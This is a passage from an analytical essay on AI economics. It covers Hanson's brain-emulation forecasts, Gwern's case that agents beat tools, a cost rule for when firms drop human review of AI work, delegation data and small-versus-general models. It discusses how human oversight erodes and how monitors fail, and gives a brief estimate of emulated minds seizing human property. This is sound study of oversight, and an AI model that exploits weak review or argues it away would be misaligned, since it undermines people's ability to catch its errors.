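| Ems are robot-like | 6 |
| Ems are slaves and own nothing | 2 |
| Ems have less reason to gather in cities | 2 |
| Ems are too alike for many small innovations | 1 |
| Ems are vulnerable to computer viruses and theft | 1 |

Hanson says that without the premise that ems are robot-like, he would be only 31% wrong. That figure counts all six of those passages as agreements. If they are left out, Caplan rejects six of 13, or 46%. These percentages measure how often Caplan disagrees with Hanson, not how accurate Hanson is, because nobody can check the predictions against a real em. Two thirds of Caplan's objections concern the ems' docility or legal status.

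### Who controls the copying

Caplan later explained his reasoning. He thinks most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human either. Humans will decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. With no law against enslaving ems, self-interest will lead them to copy docile people and treat the copies as property. Docile workers are unlikely to rebel.

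Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned must therefore be volunteers who expect decent treatment, unless someone kills them against their will. He also expects them to be successful people from a world that forbids slavery. But he concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law ever allowed it, copies of one enslaved em could fill every job in which slavery was more efficient.

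The premise of competition doesn't settle this, because it implies that employers will hire whichever worker gives the best results for the cost, but not who decides whether to make another copy. If the lawyer in Hanson's example decides, employers have to offer a life she would accept, and ems will keep wishes of their own. If an owner decides, her wishes matter only where they affect her work. As Hanson told io9, "supply and demand doesn't tell you who owns stuff". Competition between countries might favour one legal system over another, but only if either free or enslaved ems were clearly more productive, and the two economists disagree about that.

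Caplan thinks that docile ems would leave biological humans rich and in charge, but that human-like ems would probably turn on them. He supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If ems run so fast that a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance of a seizure that year is about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth.

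### Language models came first

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, but language models already write software and do office work. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, and at that rate the rest would take centuries, with the full path taking two to four. He underestimated how fast statistical learning would improve, although he had considered it. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he defined ordinary AI as "hand-coded algorithms including statistics". Training turned out to offer the same shortcut that he expected from scanning, since developers can produce a capable model without understanding how it works. He could not have determined from economics which technology would be ready first. He was still presenting the scenario in a talk, *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

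Several of his conclusions apply to any workers that are cheap to copy. By his wage formula, the price of a model's work is the cost of inference, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever margin the lack of rivals allows. That margin can be larger on the most demanding work, where the leading developers have few rivals. Work would also concentrate in a few models, as it does in a few clans in his forecast, as long as buyers don't need variety. Spurs carry over as well, since a developer can start a copy of a model for one task and stop it afterwards, without first finding someone willing to end.

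The forecast for human wages doesn't depend on ems either. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines of any kind that gradually take over human jobs. At first they make the remaining human work more valuable and wages rise, but eventually they can replace so much of it that wages fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about AI that can do all human work. Better technology could keep wages up for a time, but land and energy would eventually become the limit. The chain is therefore less certain than Hanson's example of the lawyer suggests. If wages' share of output falls from 60% to 6%, total wages still rise as long as output grows more than tenfold.

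Language models fit Caplan's assumptions about who controls copying better than Hanson's. The developer owns a closed model and can run as many copies as customers will pay for, without needing a volunteer's consent. Caplan now makes the same forecast about human-level AI in *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, on Bet On It, arguing that it will obey its owners because nearly all customers want it to. Developers can train for obedience directly instead of searching for docile people to copy, though customer demand doesn't guarantee that the training works.

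The forecasts that depended on ems having human minds now have much less support. Hanson expected ems to be mostly 50 or older in subjective years, to marry, to be religious, to trust their clans and to retire after a few centuries, all because human workers age, form attachments and tire of things. His reply to Alexander also assumed that engineers could barely modify emulated brains. Developers retrain language models every few months, so that difficulty would not protect a trait that costs money and brings in none.

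## When dropping human oversight pays

Developers can copy a language model as easily as employers in Hanson's scenario copy an em (a brain emulation), but they can't do the same with the people who check what the model does. Each firm therefore has to decide how much checking is worth paying for.

### Why agents might beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, makes the best-known argument that firms will drop human oversight. Gwern was responding to a proposal to make AI safe by building only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used Google Maps as the model for such a tool, since it ranks the possible routes and the driver chooses one. Gwern replied that agents would be faster and more intelligent than such tools.

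The argument from speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can make trading at most twice as fast. Suppose an AI system works on a task for 54 minutes and a person then checks the result for six. Dropping the check saves only 10% of the time. If a new model does the same work ten times faster, the check takes longer than the work, and dropping it cuts the total time by more than half.

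Dropping human oversight has long paid in high-speed trading. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour while the staff tried to work out what was wrong. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because no firm in that business could be profitable with many people in the loop.

Human checks sometimes do harm even when they cost nothing. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the players, many of them not grandmasters, mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is an unusually clear case, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In most jobs, the person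 also knows things about the customer that the AI doesn't.

Gwern's argument from intelligence is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to compute and which data to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which an alloy melts, to within 1% of a known range. It needs roughly 100 measurements if it picks temperatures at random, but only seven if it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range. Gwern gives many similar examples, such as image classifiers that choose which part of a picture to examine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games didn't contain.

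Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has had enough experience to learn when it shouldn't act.

A system can choose its own data and decide how long to think, and still wait for a person's approval before it sends a payment. The argument from intelligence therefore has less to do with human oversight than it seems to. If Gwern is right about intelligence, firms will buy systems that have learned by acting, but whether they let those systems act unchecked depends much more on the argument from speed.

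The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the argument from intelligence. He thinks most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, which involves no actions. For GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, he estimates that 99.9% of the computation went into prediction, with a little extra training to turn the predictor into a chatbot. He sees tools and agents as different specialities that both get most of their ability from the large predictor. Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay involved.

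The 99.9% figure is out of date because developers now use a much larger share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from what succeeds. But Barak's broader point fits current products, in which the same model can answer questions in a chat window or work alone for hours. A firm that uses its AI only as a tool may therefore lose mainly time and very little intelligence.

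### Carlsmith on the incentive to build planners

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a related question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022): would developers have strong incentives to build systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed? He uses "incentive" broadly. In his sense, if flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

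He gives most weight to how useful planning is. Selling a new product or running an experiment involves choosing actions for their likely results, often with few chances for trial and error, so a system that can't plan will be of limited use. Planning could also come from the available training techniques. Many jobs offer little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one system that learns new tasks quickly, and the best way to do that may be to train a planner. Finally, planning could be an unintended by-product. A system trained hard enough to predict text might start to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not be able to tell.

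Carlsmith was cautious about this, partly because he thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities AI would need from those humans use for the same task. He also noted that AI systems in 2022 mostly didn't plan, which might have been a clue to which kinds of system would be valuable. Agents that work through long programming tasks are now among the leading developers' main products, which suggests that planning is valuable after all.

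Carlsmith agreed with Gwern about oversight. A firm could build a planner from several parts and have people do some of the steps, including the checks. But he expected pressure to automate more of the steps as people increasingly slowed down fast systems. To predict when a firm will give in to that pressure, a forecaster needs to compare the cost of checking with the cost of mistakes.

### The review rule

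Suppose it costs a firm *h* to have a person review one piece of AI work. The work contains an error with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *q* of errors, and an uncaught error costs the firm *L*.

Without review, the expected cost of errors is *pL*. With review, the firm pays *h* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of *h* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Dropping review is cheaper when

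*pL* < *h* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

and subtracting *p*(1 − *q*)*L* from both sides and then dividing by *qL* gives

*p* < *h* ÷ (*qL*)

Suppose human review costs $20 per task and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the firm $500. Review then saves money only if the AI makes errors in more than 5% of tasks (20 ÷ (0.8 × 500)). At an error rate of 8%, review prevents an average loss of $32 per task, so the firm keeps it. If a better model lowers the error rate to 3%, review prevents an average loss of only $12 per task, so the firm drops it.

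Customers may then be worse off with the better model. Without a reviewer, 3% of the new model's tasks reach them with an error, compared with 1.6% when a reviewer checked the old model's work.

The firm counts only the losses it bears. If four fifths of the $500 falls on other people, an error costs the firm $100 and the threshold rises to 25%. At an error rate of 10%, a $20 review would prevent losses of $40, but only $8 of that would be the firm's. At error rates between 5% and 25%, the firm saves money by dropping the review, even though the review would prevent total losses greater than its cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of the whole economy, in which firms' spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level as their liability for AI failures approaches zero. Insurance requirements, lawsuits and damage to a firm's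 reputation raise that spending.

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of *L*. If one error in a thousand costs $1 million and the rest cost $500, the average error costs about $1,500 and the threshold falls to about 1.7%. A firm that has seen only a few hundred errors has probably never seen a $1 million one, so it will set *L* at $500 and drop review too soon.

### How good and how cheap the reviewers are

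The 80% catch rate in the example may be too high. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a long line of research showing that people are bad at sustained monitoring and lose the skills it requires when a machine does the work. It also cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 20%, because the firm pays the same $20 for a review that catches a quarter as many errors.

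Reviewers also seem to check more closely when they think it is worth the effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. This suggests that *q* will fall as models improve. A programmer who has approved the last 50 requests without finding a problem has little reason to read the next one carefully. But most of this research is about people who review suggestions, and researchers have rarely tested whether the findings also apply to agents that act on their own for hours.

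A reviewer can also add mistakes, as the chess players did. If these mistakes cost the firm an average of $10 per task, they add to the cost of review and raise the threshold to 7.5%.

The firm can do better by applying the rule to each task instead of reviewing everything or nothing. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 tasks have an error rate of 2% and the other 100 have an error rate of 20%. The average is 3.8%, below the threshold, so a firm that looked only at the average would drop review altogether. Reviewing just the 100 risky tasks would cost $2,000 and prevent $8,000 in losses. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) formalizes this choice. It models a business process as a series of decisions, each of which either stays with the AI, with a penalty for errors, or goes to a person at a higher cost. If one decision doesn't affect the next, the cheapest policy is the review rule with a reviewer who catches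 every error.

Selective review requires some way to tell which tasks are risky. *The Checking Problem*, a July 2026 paper about AI in regulated firms, measures how much this can reduce checking. If a tool doesn't indicate its confidence, a reviewer has to check all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers needed to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted level in 17 of 20 test configurations. Having the tool verify its own answers reduced the share only slightly further, to 44%, while taking 2.3 times as long and letting errors exceed the limit. Developers who want people to stay involved can therefore do a lot by making review cheaper. At $10 per review, the threshold in the original example would fall to 2.5%.

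An AI reviewer is cheaper still, which helps explain why Anthropic and Amazon replaced the user's approval with a second model's instead of removing approval entirely. If an AI review costs $1 and catches half the errors, it pays for itself as long as the error rate is at least 0.4%. But AI review also weakens the case for human review. Suppose the AI doing the work makes errors in 8% of tasks, which makes a human reviewer worth paying for. Adding an AI reviewer cuts the error rate to 4%, which is below the 5% threshold, so human review no longer pays for itself.

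### RAND's tool and agent economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses a RAND model to estimate how much a whole economy might gain from agents. The model compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where agents can replace both workers and researchers, and where the number of agents can eventually grow faster than investment in the hardware to run them.

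Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. The Agent World grew faster than the Tool World, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The average is higher because growth was explosive in a few runs. By 2045, the Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's. The Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, but only by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

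The assumptions account for much of this result. Human population growth limits growth in the Tool World but not in the Agent World, and Sytsma calls the Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising" for this reason. Each agent does the work of one to ten people, so it is never worse than a human worker, while a tool adds 10% to 90% to a researcher's output. Sytsma also assumes that developers have made agents safe and that the economy adapts to them without disruption. The 2% is therefore how often tools win when agents are safe and at least as good as people, not the probability that tools will win in reality.

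Even on these assumptions, tools could be the better choice. Sytsma calculates that the Tool World would be preferable over the period to 2045 if its safety and other benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is a low price if tools would in fact avoid a catastrophe.

An economy-wide gain also differs from a firm's incentive. Much of the extra growth in the Agent World comes from new ideas that raise productivity everywhere, and a firm that replaces its researchers with agents captures only part of that gain. When the firm considers dropping review, it compares the $20 it would save with its own share of the expected losses. So it may keep reviewers whom the economy would be better off without, or drop reviewers whose work mostly protects other people. Sytsma's growth gap is a better guide to what governments might want,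 especially if they compare their growth with other countries'.

### How much people delegate

If Gwern is right, people should hand over more of their work as models improve. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers a partial test. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, which it calls a "directive" conversation, or if the user only sends back brief corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, develops the work together with Claude or asks for feedback.

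| Share of conversations on Claude.ai | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

Delegation rose quickly until August 2025, but more than half of the rise in directive conversations disappeared within three months. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation, which the August figures exaggerated. The next reading, in February 2026, didn't show that trend, with augmentation reaching 53%, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

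Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of such uses were automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The review rule would predict this difference, because a firm can choose tasks where errors are rare or do little damage, and it usually writes the software to save its employees' time.

By February 2026, however, automation had also fallen sharply among these business uses, which is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the traffic, and that it splits each job into many small requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification. So a job that runs for an hour without a human could look less automated in the data than a single translation request.

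The mid-2026 report avoids some of this problem by comparing people who wanted the same thing. Anthropic found that when users wanted a blog post or an article, the median conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Across all kinds of work, Claude Code users gave the model 0.37 points more autonomy on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Most of the gap remained when both groups used the same model. This supports Barak's view that one model can serve as either a tool or an agent, and suggests that the product around the model strongly affects how much people delegate.

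None of these figures directly measures whether people review the output. Someone who asks for a translation in one message may still read every line before sending it to a client. The Index also covers only one company's customers. The people who delegate most may have moved from the chat window to Claude Code, which would lower the shares in the table even if nobody delegated less.

One result counts against a simple version of the forecast. In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to give it directive tasks, and more likely to develop the work with it step by step. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. These users may have been more skilled to begin with, or those with bad results may have left. But if they have learned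 from experience, staying involved helps them work out what they want as well as catch errors, and the review rule leaves out the first of these benefits.

### Review as the bottleneck in programming

Programming gives a better test, because firms record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study tracked 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes).

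By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but its number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company kept up mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

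The review rule explains how this could happen even if the AI's code was no more accurate than before. When reviewers are short of time, an hour spent on one change delays another, so the cost of a review goes up. If it doubles from $20 to $40, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 10%. Faster AI can therefore lead developers to drop human review, and a developer racing a rival to release a product has even more reason to do so.

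Less human review didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain. A security hole that nobody has found would not appear in either measure. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the same change would probably be slower elsewhere.

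People still reviewed two thirds of the changes, but some firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Some other programmers insist that people must "own the merge button", meaning they make the final decision to accept a change, while others want human review only for certain kinds of risk. The review rule predicts this range of views, because a bug in a photo filter does much less harm than a bug in a payment system.

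### The business case for control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use economics to reach the opposite conclusion from Gwern. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect firms to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect it to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

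This argument and Gwern's rely on the same rule but use different estimates. Gwern expects the AI's error rate to fall and the relative cost of human time to rise, which makes review a bad investment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to stay frequent and expensive enough for control to pay. They are most likely to be right where the firm bears the losses and notices them quickly, as a bank would if an agent sent money to the wrong account. Their argument is much weaker when the losses fall on other people or take years to appear.

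A firm can also control an agent without requiring a human to approve its actions. It can limit which files the agent may open, keep a record of everything it does, or have another model check its actions. The AI reviewers in Claude Code and at the company that He and colleagues studied are consistent with both the claim that firms want control and Gwern's claim that they don't want to wait for people. But they count against the idea that the desire for control will keep humans in the loop.

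In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI "transformative" but argued that its effects would depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They also asked for a broad set of defences against AI risks, especially those that help society withstand failures, so they do not rely on firms' self-interest alone.

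The software company's experience supports the view that firms adjust slowly. Even with an order from the top and an unlimited budget for AI tools, it took ten months to double its output. Output barely changed when the order came, and rose mainly as developers used the tools more. Slow adjustment delays the loss of human review but doesn't reverse it. Once a firm has rebuilt its work around AI reviewers, it has little reason to bring people back unless mistakes start to cost it more.

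## One general model or many specialised ones

A firm that uses an AI programmer and an AI reviewer could run both on the same general model or buy a specialised system for each job. In 2019, many writers on AI risk expected a single system that could learn any job and would pursue goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, thought AI development was heading towards a range of separate services.

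### Drexler's comprehensive services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how developers produce AI. They choose a task that people want done, such as translation, and do research and development until a system can do it. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take those over, which makes new services faster to develop. Drexler expected this to continue until AI services covered nearly every task, including the development of further services, and called the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could do, without any of them having to be a general agent.

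Customers could still buy agents, but as one product among many. Drexler argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provided, contradicting Gwern's argument that agents would win. Separate services can also compete and check each other's work.

A specialised service could still know a great deal. A translator benefits from knowing about law, medicine and cookery, even if it only translates. Drexler also recommended services as a safer way to build AI, so his report is partly advice to developers and only partly a forecast.

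### How much belongs in one system

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared Drexler's question to an old one about how large firms grow. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected capitalism to leave each industry with one main monopolist, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow so large. Economists explain a firm's size partly by what it makes itself and what it buys. A car maker may design its own engines, because they have to fit the rest of the car, but it buys office paper from whoever sells it cheaply. By the same reasoning, AI tasks would form a "lump" within one system only if splitting them were much less efficient, for example because they need close coordination.

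The critics Hanson quotes expected larger, less specialised systems. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on the whole task had worked better than a system assembled from parts. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computing, but thought a single general agent would later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic argued that if many services need similar abilities, combining them would be more efficient.

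Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a wider scope will need more. This is a reasonable answer to Shah, but it doesn't address the point about shared abilities. An AI legal assistant and an AI travel agent both have to understand English, and a developer would rather not pay to teach that twice.

### When sharing a model pays

Economies of scope are savings from making several products together instead of separately. A bakery that has heated its oven for bread can bake cakes for little more than the price of the ingredients.

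Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and $0.1 million to adapt to each task, while a separate model for each task costs $5 million. For *n* tasks, the general model costs 100 + 0.1*n* million dollars and the separate models cost 5*n* million. The general model is cheaper when *n* is more than 100 ÷ 4.9, or about 20.4, which means 21 or more tasks.

A general model is usually larger than any one task requires, so it also costs more to run. If this adds $1 million per task, the shared model wins only from 26 tasks, because 100 ÷ 3.9 is about 25.6. In general, the shared model wins when

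number of tasks > training cost ÷ (cost of a separate model − adaptation cost − extra running cost)

The shared model needs more tasks to win when adaptation costs more. If adaptation cost $2 million per task and running the shared model cost nothing extra, it would need 34 tasks instead of 21. Heavier use favours separate models, because the shared model's extra running cost grows with use and the cost of training doesn't. If customers used each service three times as much, the extra $1 million would become $3 million and the threshold would rise from 26 tasks to 53. At five times as much use, each added task would cost more with the shared model than with a separate one, so the shared model couldn't win at any number of tasks.

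The firm that needs the task done rarely pays the whole $100 million. If a developer has already trained the general model and sells access to many customers, a firm with a single task can use it for $1.1 million plus the developer's margin, compared with $5 million for a specialised model. The firm will probably choose the general model, even though it has far fewer than 26 tasks.

The firm can also have a small model trained to imitate the general model's answers on one task (distillation). Suppose this costs $0.5 million, and the small model is as good as a separately trained one and as cheap to run. The small model is then cheaper than the general model, which costs $1.1 million. Heavy use could therefore lead to many small models that all depend on one expensive model.

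### What foundation models changed

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early foundation model from OpenAI. In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed how much such models would matter. He had read it as suggesting that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. Training a new model each time is affordable when training is cheap, but very wasteful when a capable model needs an enormous amount of computing.

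In Barnett's example, if each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, automation spreads slowly from the most profitable tasks to the least. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and each task then costs another $1 billion, the economy goes quickly from almost no automation to almost complete automation, a far bigger lump than Hanson expected. Barnett also thought the cost of training would leave only a few firms making the best models. He still expected specialised versions for tasks that don't need a general model's full abilities. An AI translator, for example, probably wouldn't need all the abilities that an AI chief executive might.

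Drexler reassessed his forecast in the same year and thought its general picture fitted quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined a specialised system behind each service, but a single technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a role with some extra training or just a prompt. He also accepted that language models had weakened his argument against general agents, and thought developers would probably build such agents.

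Drexler's reassessment makes the forecast harder to test, because if one model used in ten roles counts as ten services, almost any successful AI product confirms it. Asking separately who trains the models and how firms use them is more informative. On training, Barnett's account has held up better, since three companies now sell the most capable models and each model does many kinds of work.

### The case for small models

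*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, argues that specialisation will return inside agents. An agent breaks a job into steps, many of them narrow and repetitive, such as working out what a command means or filling in the fields that another program requires. Belcak and colleagues think small models can handle most of these steps. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

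Agents also produce the data needed to replace their large models. A developer can record what the large model does at each step, sort the records into recurring tasks, and train a small model on each task. Belcak and colleagues suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. They estimate that small models could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They base these figures on descriptions of what the agents do and report no tests.

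NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells chips and software for running small models, and two of the model families that Belcak and colleagues praise are its own. It also sells the chips that run large models, so its interest isn't entirely on one side.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models are harder to keep in constant use. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per answer as a large one when both are fully used. If the small model is in use only 5% of the time and the large one all the time, each answer costs the same. A company that serves thousands of customers with one general model can keep its chips in use much more easily than a firm running a dozen small models of its own. Belcak and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on whether the savings from small models outweigh the cost of idle chips.

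### What firms actually run

The evidence from 2025 mostly favoured large general models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 detailed case studies and a wider survey of people who build agents. In the case studies, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, and 14 used models without further training. Teams said that running even an expensive model cost very little compared with the time of the doctors or engineers it helped. Further training also tied them to one version of a model, so they had to repeat the work when a new version came out.

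Many firms use several models, but often for reasons other than specialisation. In the same survey, 13 of 22 agents combined models. Some teams needed one model for speech and another for text, while others kept an old model because a newer one broke their prompts. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from more than a thousand customers of the company's monitoring software, found that over 70% of them used three or more models in 2026, but were also slow to retire old ones. Datadog describes agents as "still largely monolithic", because 59% of requests to them involved only one service call.

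Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the argument for small models on a working home-automation system. The system calls a language model for five jobs, and they compared nine models on each, using 280 cases. Gemma4 26B, the best all-round model they could run on their own machine, did about as well as Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 5 on everything except writing code.

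| Job | Gemma4 26B, run locally | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of request | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Classify a home-management request | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Choose which devices to operate | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code for it | 80.0% | 100.0% |

When Sonnet 5 did all five jobs, choosing devices accounted for 81% of the bill. Each of those calls includes a list of every device in the building, about 28,000 tokens on average. A local model could do this job nearly as well. In a live trial, the system completed 39 of 43 requests when Sonnet 5 did everything. It completed the same number at 28% of the cost when Sonnet 5 did only the planning and the code. With local models alone, it completed 35.

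The saving doesn't include the cost of the local computer, an NVIDIA machine that the researchers received through a grant from the company. The samples are also small. In the five cases where only one of the two models chose the right devices, that model was always Sonnet 5, so a larger test might well show a real difference. Some of the smaller models would be unsafe in a home. When asked for a device that the building didn't have, one of them operated a different device 87% of the time.

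All the local models in this test were open-weight general models, and Kasnesis and colleagues didn't train any of them for a particular job. Their result supports mixing models of different sizes, but it is much weaker evidence on whether firms should train a separate model for each task, as Belcak and colleagues recommend.

How much a firm saves by mixing models depends on which calls account for most of the cost. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) studied a team of agents that operates a phone. When only one agent, the Cortex, kept the large model and the others used a cheap one, the success rate didn't change significantly, but the cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12. Mixing can also improve results. In an experiment in *LLMRouter* (2026), software that picked a model for each agent scored an average of 76.48, compared with 71.48 for always using the largest model.

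### Sub-agents in programming tools

In programming tools, a main agent now starts sub-agents to do parts of a job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* recommends using a large model to plan and make the final judgement, and small models to search the code and read long files. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) instead has a cheaper model do the work and call a larger one for advice.

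Claude Code, however, has moved away from using a small specialist. In October 2025 its product manager, Catherine Wu, announced that Explore, the sub-agent that searches a user's code, would run on the small model Haiku 4.5 (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). In July 2026 Anthropic switched Explore to the model the user had chosen for the main session, capped at Opus, its large model (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, other sub-agents also use the main model unless the user picks another, and differ mainly in their instructions and the tools they may use.

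Saving money on a search can cost more overall if the search misses a file that all the later work depends on. Small models can trail larger ones by much more on some tasks than on others. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4% on a coding test, against 57.7% for the full model, but only 47.7% against 86.0% on a test of finding details in long texts.

Deployment may have become more modular since 2019, but mostly because firms give general models different instructions and tools. Firms can easily add or drop this kind of specialisation. Drexler predicted the variety of roles more accurately than the systems that would fill them, and agents have become a more central product than he expected.

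It also weakens one of the safety advantages Drexler saw in separate services. Barnett pointed out that when most AI systems are built on a few base models, a fault in one can spread through the whole economy. If a coding agent and its reviewer share a base model, the reviewer may well miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

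## How costs set the size, thinking time and readability of models

Every developer that sells a model has to decide how large to make it. A larger model usually gives better answers, but each answer costs more to produce. Developers can estimate this trade-off before training, so size is one of the few traits we can forecast numerically from competition.

### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

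Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use a standard approximation for the cost of a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens. Running the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Over the model's lifetime this gives

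total operations = 6*ND* + 2*N* × tokens served

where the tokens served include those the model reads as well as those it writes. A smaller *N* makes every served token cheaper, while extra training data is a one-off cost. A developer that expects heavy use should therefore build a smaller model and make up for the lost quality with more data.

The best-known formula for how much more data comes from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published version fitted the data poorly, and estimated it again:

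loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ *D*^0.3658

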